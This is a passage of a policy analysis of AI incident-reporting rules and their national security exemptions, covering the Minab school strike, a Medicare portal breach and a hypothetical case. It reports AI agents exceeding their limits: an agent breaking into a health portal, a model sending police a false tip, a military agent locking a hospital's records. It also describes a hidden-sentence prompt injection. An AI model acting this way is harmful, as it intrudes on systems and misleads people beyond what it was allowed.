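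The White House's general rules on how federal agencies use AI, issued in April 2025, exclude national security systems. The armed forces investigate their own accidents and can brief congressional committees in secret, but they are not required to tell anyone outside the security establishment, even in outline.

One serious military incident is publicly known. In spring 2026, American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to unnamed sources cited in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). An intelligence report had relied on an inaccurate chatbot answer and wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had written at least part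 of it.

Apparently no rule would have required anyone to report this incident. Nobody died, so it would not meet California's definition, and the interception would have been federal activity anyway. The EU Act would not cover a chatbot that the American military used outside the EU. Even the broad definition in the voluntary practices does not seem to fit, because the practices are about agents that escape control and take actions their operators have not authorised. Here the danger came from people who trusted a chatbot's wrong answer.

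AI companies are a possible but limited source of information about military incidents. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. If one of their models misbehaved there, the company might find out and might report it under the voluntary practices. The report would then go to the NSA or a Pentagon official, both within the department that had the accident.

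### The Senate bill on defence contractors

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed making some of this reporting compulsory. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The bill had not passed when Vincent (2026) reported on it in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

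These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions". At least every 90 days, they would certify that their disclosures to the Pentagon were still accurate and complete.

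The bill's deadline for the worst events is as short as those of New York and Illinois, and its triggers are wider, because a model acting on its own would have to be reported even if it hurt no one. All reports would go to the Pentagon, which, as Vincent describes the bill, would not have to tell civilian regulators, allies or the public. The bill thus treats national security as a reason for more reporting, but through a separate channel, which fits its main concerns of spies and sabotage. It would also apply to some failures inside military programmes that no other rule covers, provided the contractor could see them.

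A broader federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour incident-reporting deadline for frontier developers in general and create a public register of large developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm. The bill would therefore cover many more incidents than the state laws do.

### Alerts between Washington and Beijing

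None of the rules so far requires a government to warn a rival. The United States proposed a step in that direction in September 2026. Before President Xi's visit to Washington that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a new AI dialogue in which each government would alert the other to AI incidents that might affect national security, TechSpot reported. Bessent compared AI with other cross-border activity and said the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other.

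Officials did not say which agencies would run the proposed system or which incidents would trigger an alert. The phrase "national security implications" describes an incident's effects without specifying whose system must have caused it. It could cover a commercial agent breaking into a power company or a military drone straying across a border. But either government could read the phrase as covering only companies' systems, which would leave out the incidents that the other side most needs to understand.

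Trump and Xi ended their two-day summit without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from an American security institute. Only the plan that US officials had announced beforehand remained. George Chen, a consultant quoted by TechSpot, called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy, although no text of it had been published.

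The closest nuclear parallel is the 1971 accident agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which also came from a fear of misunderstanding. American and Chinese security experts have separately called for a dedicated military hotline so that neither side mistakes accidental or unauthorised AI activity for a deliberate attack. The 1976 code words had nearly the same purpose. Neither government has publicly endorsed the hotline. A working line could have been useful in spring 2026 if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, because Washington would have needed to explain quickly that it had acted on a false report. It is unclear whether Washington would have admitted this to Beijing.

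China's generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they exclude systems that only the Chinese army uses, without needing a military exemption. Under these rules, providers that find illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A separate set of rules requires timely reports from providers of deepfake services. The reports go to Chinese regulators, and the rules give foreign governments no right to them.

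### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September, the week of the summit, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for common international standards. *AI事故誰通報？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), reports that Altman wanted governments to measure AI models' capabilities in comparable ways, grade incidents on a shared scale and report them quickly. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new threats.

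Altman named no body to receive the reports and no deadline. In a policy paper published two days earlier, OpenAI said it did not want its standards to become a licence or a compulsory review before a model's release, and it left each government to decide whether to write them into law. It suggested that the United States should lead, working with AI institutes in ten other countries, including Australia, Britain, India and Japan. China is not on the list as 林 gives it.

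According to this account, neither the speech nor the paper dealt with incidents in military systems. A shared scale might still help with these, because if governments agreed on what a grade-three incident was, an army could report one without describing the system that caused it, much as a content exemption would allow. But someone would first have to decide that armies should report incidents, and Altman did not ask the Council for that.

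### The exemptions compared

The table sets out what each rule or proposal provides. The last four rows are not binding law.

| Rule or proposal | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Words on national security | Position of military incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Scope exemption for systems; unclear for models |
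| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; ten or two in grave cases | As above | Scope exemption |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments share information with one another; no incident duty | None | "Matters relating to national defence"; "national security interests" | Scope exemption, optional for national security |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Lawful activity of the federal government" | Partial scope exemption |
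| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | Definition close to California's | Presumably as in California |
| White House task force's demand | AI companies, to federal officials | Immediately | No exemption announced | Demand addressed to companies only |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations training or testing agents, to the three agencies | Voluntary | No exception in the definitions | Could apply, but nobody has to follow them |
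| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Large AI contractors, to the Pentagon | 72 hours or seven days | Reports exist to protect national security | Separate channel into the Pentagon |
| US proposal to China | Each government, to the other | Undecided | "potential national security implications" | Possible separate channel |

### The breach of the Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how these rules work when harm crosses a border. In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, in an email to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The breach made news around the time Altman was asking the Security Council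 for rapid reporting.

OpenAI does not seem to have broken any of the rules in the table. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, so California's deadlines did not apply, and the laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. If the breach counted as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office. The task force did not issue its demand until October, and it reportedly asked for disclosure to the US government. None of these rules required anyone to notify the Australian government.

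AI rules outside the EU have no equivalent of the Early Notification Convention's duty to warn affected states. Even if OpenAI had told the US government at once, no published rule would have required American officials to warn Australia. They might well have done so anyway, because the two countries are close allies and their intelligence agencies share a great deal. A country without that relationship would have less reason to expect a warning.

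Australia's own laws offered limited help, because rules on cyber incidents generally require the attacked organisation to report, and it cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The organisation is in roughly the same position as a government downwind of an unreported reactor accident, but a careful intruder may not set off alarms as radiation does.

Another weakness of the deadlines is that California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. In a smaller American case in July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which had passed before the company knew. The voluntary practices recommend monitoring but do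 not require it.

The Medicare breach involved a commercial AI agent and a civilian database. If the agent had belonged to a defence ministry or an intelligence service, the European and Council of Europe exemptions would have applied, and the American demand for disclosure would not have been addressed to its owner. The Australian government would also have had more trouble working out what had happened, because an accidental intrusion by a foreign intelligence service's AI agent closely resembles espionage. An early message could have kept the government from mistaking the accident for spying, but the service would have had to admit that it had such an agent and had lost control of it.

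The practical obstacles to reporting a commercial breach, at least, were small. Australia's cyber security centre takes incident reports at all hours, so OpenAI had a better option than writing to a public inbox. The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA.

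## Arguments for and against exempting national security from AI incident reporting

The case for exempting armed forces from AI incident reporting rests largely on the need to protect military secrets. OpenAI had no such secrets to protect when it took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but a defence ministry in the same position would have had some. Supporters of an exemption can also point out that governments left weapons accidents out of mandatory nuclear accident notification in 1986, and that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states eventually joined the resulting treaty. How much this precedent helps their case depends on how closely an AI incident resembles a nuclear accident.

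### Whether states would join without an exemption

A treaty on AI incidents would be worth little without the United States and China, which have the most capable models. Neither is likely to accept a binding duty to tell the other when a military system fails. The American government refused such a duty for nuclear weapons in 1986, even though it already knew what kinds of accidents they could have. A government that signed an AI treaty today would be promising to report failures in systems it has not built yet. With an exemption, both governments might join a treaty that covers commercial systems, which would be better than having no treaty.

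MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and advise the two governments against seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms. They want technical experts from both sides to exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. The governments might also commit to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. MacCarthy and Schonander are cautious partly because a meeting on military AI in Geneva in May 2024 drifted into politics and trade. The US had sent technical experts to it, while China had sent political and foreign-policy officials.

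Others hope for more. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, thinks the talks could produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including on autonomous military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's.

The argument that rival governments would not join a treaty without a military exemption is fairly strong but untested. No government is on record as having threatened in 1986 to stay out of a treaty that covered weapons, and the United States later accepted the International Health Regulations, which have no military exemption.

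But most AI incident rules are domestic laws, for which the argument that exemptions encourage participation largely fails. A company cannot opt out of California's law, and Congress can order the Pentagon to report without its consent. A legislature that copies the nuclear exemption into a domestic law therefore loses coverage without gaining participants. The exemption may help win votes for the law, which is a separate reason to include it. The EU is a partial exception because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

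### Secrecy, and reports that disclose an attack

A rival learns from even a short notice that an army uses AI for a certain task and that the system can fail at it. A rival that collects such notices for several years may work out where the army depends on AI most.

AI incident reports can also help people cause the same failure again, which is mostly not a danger with nuclear accident reports. Reporting that a warhead burned, for example, does not show anyone how to set fire to another. To explain why an AI model failed, an engineer may have to describe the input that caused the failure, and that input may work on every other copy of the model until the developer fixes the flaw. Suppose a sentence hidden in a captured document makes an army's model leave out warnings about civilians. Anyone who reads that sentence in an incident report can plant it in more documents.

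The risk that an adversary could exploit a reported flaw is a good reason to limit what a report contains and who reads it first, but not to abandon reporting. Software companies have handled the same problem for decades by privately telling a product's maker about a flaw and publishing the details after it is repaired. An army could likewise report the effects of a failure at once and the cause later. This approach works less well in wartime, when the repair may take months and commanders may prefer a flawed system to none.

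The US military has disclosed a fair amount about its use of AI at times of its own choosing. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped find targets for that month's strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had publicly said this about individual strikes. The software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse intelligence.

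The Pentagon was similarly open during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 12 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference held by the contractor Palantir how the military was using the company's Maven Smart System in the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said the system combined radar signals, drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with which munitions.

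That same week, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role in a strike on an Iranian school, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a fair reason to wait, but the fact that AI helps choose targets was evidently not secret.

People who report in confidence also have to worry about what the recipient will do. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a government crackdown on Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days later the government restricted foreign access to it and to a more capable version, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5.

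The restrictions may have been justified, but a company that has watched officials act this quickly on a private warning may hesitate to report a problem with its own model. GovAI recommends that regulators try out safe harbours, which would give some protection to companies that report early and candidly. Governments have a similar worry about separate channels, since a rival could publish a confidential notice or use it in an unrelated dispute.

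### Voluntary promises and missing evidence

A government gives up little by making a voluntary promise, and doing so may prepare officials to act when an accident happens. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a formal agreement, and neither government made its policy conditional on the other's, but each learned something about the other's intentions.

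A weak text can also become the draft of a stronger one. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may be politically feasible only in a crisis. This fits the nuclear history, since governments took up the 1985 guidelines only after Chernobyl. A voluntary arrangement for AI incidents might be just as useful, but only if it specifies what a notice should contain. The five nuclear-weapon states never specified this for their pledges.

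The main objection is that nobody outside the government can check whether it keeps the promise. The nuclear pledges remain untested after forty years, and nuclear accidents are easier to detect than AI incidents. Radioactive iodine sets off alarms in other countries, and the mixture of isotopes and the wind direction help scientists trace the source. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victims may find only a rented server's address and commands that a human intruder could also have typed. Many failures leave even less evidence. If a model wrongly advises an army to move troops towards a border, the neighbouring country sees the troops but cannot tell that software was involved.

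According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions and rules requiring developers to keep certain data. Both would help with incidents involving commercial agents, but an intelligence service usually wants its operations to be untraceable, so it would resist putting an identifying mark on its agents.

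The lack of evidence is a problem for binding duties too, since a government can hide an incident it is legally required to report as easily as one it has only promised to report. But a law has more effect within the government, because it can require officials to keep records that legislators and inspectors can ask for, and to name someone responsible for reporting. A minister's promise does little of this unless someone sets up the procedures.

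The Pentagon has little of that machinery, and would have trouble finding staff to write incident reports if they were required. The office that has overseen its responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that made assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum did not assign this work to an office or direct any money to it.

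### Whether the most dangerous uses escape

Critics argue that exemptions exclude from reporting the uses of AI in which mistakes kill people fastest. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to find out how each one fails. Vincent mentions research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly and strike pre-emptively when time is short.

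Defenders of an exemption can answer that armed forces already investigate their own mistakes, under the laws of war and with some oversight from legislators. They can also question whether military uses are the most dangerous. The disasters that most worry people who write incident laws, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid, could begin with a model that anyone can use. The American expert made a similar comparison between reactors and warheads in 1986, and it had some merit.

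Nobody knows whether military or civilian uses of AI carry more risk, but a law can cover both. The argument that the armed forces already investigate their own incidents is stronger, but those investigations do little for outsiders if the results stay secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) analysed early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI into its targeting there. The software may not have caused the rise, and the armed forces are much better placed than a journalist to find out.

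### One model with civilian and military customers

The Early Notification Convention could list reactors because a reactor is a single object with one operator, whereas an AI model is a file that its developer can copy. One copy may help students with homework while another summarises intelligence on a classified network. A rule that exempts military systems therefore exempts only some uses of a model, but a fault that appears in one use may be present in all of them. If an army discovers that a model ignores certain instructions and does not report it, a hospital that uses the same model remains exposed to the fault.

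The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it is to separate military and civilian AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and left it out of the May agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks.

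Claude was meanwhile helping to select targets in Iran. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on the school. A law that requires developers to report incidents does not work when the developer cannot see what happened and the military user, which can, is exempt.

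The dispute also makes the reporting gap harder to close. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A government that sees a supplier's influence over its own product as a threat is unlikely to give the supplier the logs needed to write an incident report.

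Most frontier AI developers are private firms. In 1986 governments owned or licensed nearly every reactor on the Early Notification Convention's list, so a duty on the state usually reached whoever had the facts. With AI, a company may know about the model while only the defence ministry knows about the mission. But private ownership also lets legislators require companies to report without asking any army to reveal anything. A treaty could cover companies as the convention does, by making each state answerable for those under its jurisdiction or control. Under such a rule for AI, the US government would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach once it knew.

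An exemption for military use also gives operators a reason to call a failure military after it happens. A contractor might also run a risky experiment under a defence contract to qualify, or a government might move a border-surveillance system from its interior ministry to its army. Russia did something similar in its answer to the IAEA about Nyonoksa. Outsiders cannot easily dispute the label if they cannot inspect the system.

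The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's exemption makes it somewhat harder for companies to avoid reporting by relabelling products as military. A company that calls a product purely military also gives up its civilian customers. No AI company is publicly known to have relabelled a product to avoid reporting an incident, but the rules are too new for this to be strong evidence. Honest confusion may be more common, because the same model on the same servers can have both military and civilian customers. Lawmakers could avoid much of this confusion by basing the reporting requirement on who was harmed rather than on what the system was for.

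### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Philadelphia Inquirer had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

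The mistake began years before the US military used AI to select targets in Iran. The military had classified the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Officials reviewed the site several times without updating its entry.

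AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built over decades, and a simple internet search might have revealed the school. Bloomberg's report in October had a different emphasis. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much.

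Both accounts could be partly true. Analysts may have left a wrong entry in the database, and the software may then have passed it to commanders who had minutes for checks that once took hours. Nobody has shown publicly that the strike would not have happened without Maven, or that Claude handled this target. Albergotti describes Claude's role in the system as scanning and summarising documents. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

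An official report would have had to distinguish between these possibilities. The table lists the kinds of information that the Early Notification Convention requires, adapted to a targeting system, and what outsiders knew about each by late October 2026.

| Entry in the report | What was publicly known | What the military could reasonably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and harm | 28 February, Minab; 157 dead by the UN mission's count | Nothing |
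| AI systems involved | Maven, according to Bloomberg's sources; Claude's part unknown | Version and settings |
| What the systems did | Recommended the site, according to the same sources | How the software ranks targets |
| Faulty data | An outdated entry; the 2019 correction sat in an unconnected tool | Other entries in the database |
| Human checks | Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site; unclear whether an optional check of the intelligence took place | Names of staff |
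| Danger of a repeat | Not disclosed | Which other targets had old data |
| Corrections | Central Command reportedly tightened its procedures | Details an enemy could exploit |

Most of the information the public lacks would be of little use to an enemy, but it would be embarrassing and, after the UN mission's finding, could put the people involved at legal risk. Officials therefore have a motive for silence that has little to do with protecting capabilities. A safe harbour is also much harder to defend when a report may be evidence of a crime.

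Minab may not have been an AI incident. If the database alone caused the mistake, a duty to report AI failures might not apply, and only an investigation can establish the cause. The nuclear treaty avoids a similar problem by requiring notice when a release "may" cross a border. An AI rule could likewise require a first notice whenever an AI system had a substantial part in a decision that went badly wrong, and leave the cause to be determined later. Without an official account, other people draw their own conclusions about the cause. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with a summary written by AI, states as fact that Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack", although the evidence did not establish this.

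No notice could have saved the children at Minab, and Iran did not need to be told that a missile had hit a school. After a reactor accident, by contrast, the radioactive cloud takes hours to arrive, so a warning can still protect people. But thousands more strikes followed Minab, and if officers had reported within hours that the target database contained entries years out of date, commanders could have rechecked the remaining targets. That report could have stayed within the military and among allies who used the same data. Minab therefore supports fast internal reporting and a public account afterwards, but it offers little evidence on whether governments should have to notify one another.

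The Pentagon has been slow to release its findings. Lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Congressman Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not announced a date by 23 October. By then Central Command had changed its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), so the military had evidently learned enough to act well before it was willing to explain what had happened.

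### A hospital network abroad

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the rules lawmakers could choose. Country A's defence ministry runs an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. The model comes from a private company in A, which cannot see how the ministry uses it. At 2 a.m. the agent goes outside its permitted targets and enters the network of a hospital group in country B, which is neither an ally nor an enemy. It locks the patient records, and by 3 a.m. doctors are sending ambulances elsewhere. The ministry's staff notice the error and stop the agent at 6 a.m. By 9 a.m. they know which hospitals it reached. The ministry obeys whatever reporting rule applies.

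Under a scope exemption, the ministry owes no notice. The company doesn't know about the incident, so it can't report it and keeps selling a model that can act outside its limits. Technicians in B treat the break-in as an extortion attempt and wait for a demand that never comes. They cannot tell whether the intruder has gone, so restoring the records safely may take weeks. If investigators trace the traffic to A, B's government may well conclude that A attacked its hospitals.

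**Duty triggered by effects abroad.** Under this rule, a country must notify another when an incident has caused, or is likely to cause, significant harm there, regardless of who runs the system. The rule resembles the emergency notice in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. At 9 a.m. the ministry knows enough that it must warn B. By 9.30 B's government knows that an agent from A was responsible, when it stopped and how it locked the records, so the hospitals can start work that morning. But unless the rule protects secrets, A must also reveal the software flaw the agent used to enter. A's forces may want to use that flaw against their rival, which gives the ministry a strong reason to decide that the harm was not significant.

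Under a content exemption, A must still report by the same deadline but may leave out the mission, the model and the flaw. B can restore the records and knows that nobody meant to attack it, but it doesn't know how to keep out the next intruder. This problem rarely arises with radioactive fallout, because people downwind don't need to know the warhead's design to protect themselves. With a software flaw, the information B needs for protection can be the same information A wants to keep secret. A might advise the hospitals to disconnect a certain type of device without saying why, though a good technician could probably guess the reason. A could also tell the company that its model had ignored a limit, without saying where.

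**Separate channel.** If the two governments have a confidential line, an officer in A can call as soon as the staff notice the problem, before anyone has identified the hospitals. At 6.15 a.m. B's defence ministry learns that an agent accidentally entered its country's networks and that A has stopped it. This is the quickest of the four designs and the best protection against mistaken retaliation. The hospitals benefit only if the defence ministry passes the message on, and it may prefer to keep the matter quiet. A line between Washington and Beijing would not help B if B were a third country.

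| Design | Government of B | Hospitals | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exemption | Its own investigation, after weeks or never | The outage at once, the cause perhaps never | Nothing | The outage only |
| Duty triggered by effects abroad | Full account from 9.30 a.m. | Cause and remedy that morning | Only if A or B tells it | Probably within days |
| Content exemption | Effects and remedy from 9.30 a.m., without the flaw | Remedy that morning, but not how to prevent a repeat | Perhaps the fault in general terms | An outline, probably within days |
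| Separate channel | Short warning at 6.15 a.m., if it has a line | Whatever their government passes on | Nothing | Perhaps nothing |

A government could combine these designs. For example, A could phone B at 6.15, send a formal notice at 9.30 and leave the flaw out of both. None of the designs helps if the ministry's staff fail to notice what their agent has done, so monitoring agents matters at least as much as the wording of the duty. For three of the hours in this example, only people in the hospitals knew that something was wrong, and they had no way to find out whom to ask.

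### What researchers propose

Two of the more developed proposals for AI incident regimes put the duty to report on companies. One of them, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), would require a company to write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example because it cannot help someone without expert training to find and exploit software flaws.

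Anything that weakens a claim in that argument would then count as an incident, even if it hurt no one. The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and always within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could examine the model to find the cause, and could order every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

Ortega bases the proposal on American rules for civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It treats national security as something that reporting protects, much as the Senate bill on defence contractors does. The proposal concentrates on AI models that companies have released to the public, but it might still cover some military failures indirectly, because its definition of an incident depends on what the company claimed about the model. If an army's use of a public model showed that one of these claims was wrong, and the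 company found out, the company would apparently have to report it, though the army would not.

In September 2026, GovAI published seven recommendations for improving the existing rules in American states and the EU. They include reporting near misses, covering incidents during training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and regulators would check that they did so and share the lessons. None of the recommendations addresses the exemptions for military use. Without those exemptions, the recommendation on near misses would probably cover the near-interception of the Chinese ship in spring 2026.

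People who write about military AI have tended to ask for measures other than incident reporting. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to build up its capacity to evaluate models before it deploys them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Better evaluation would prevent some incidents, but evaluators also need to know what went wrong in earlier deployments. They can't learn everything that happened on a classified network from company reports or pre-deployment tests.
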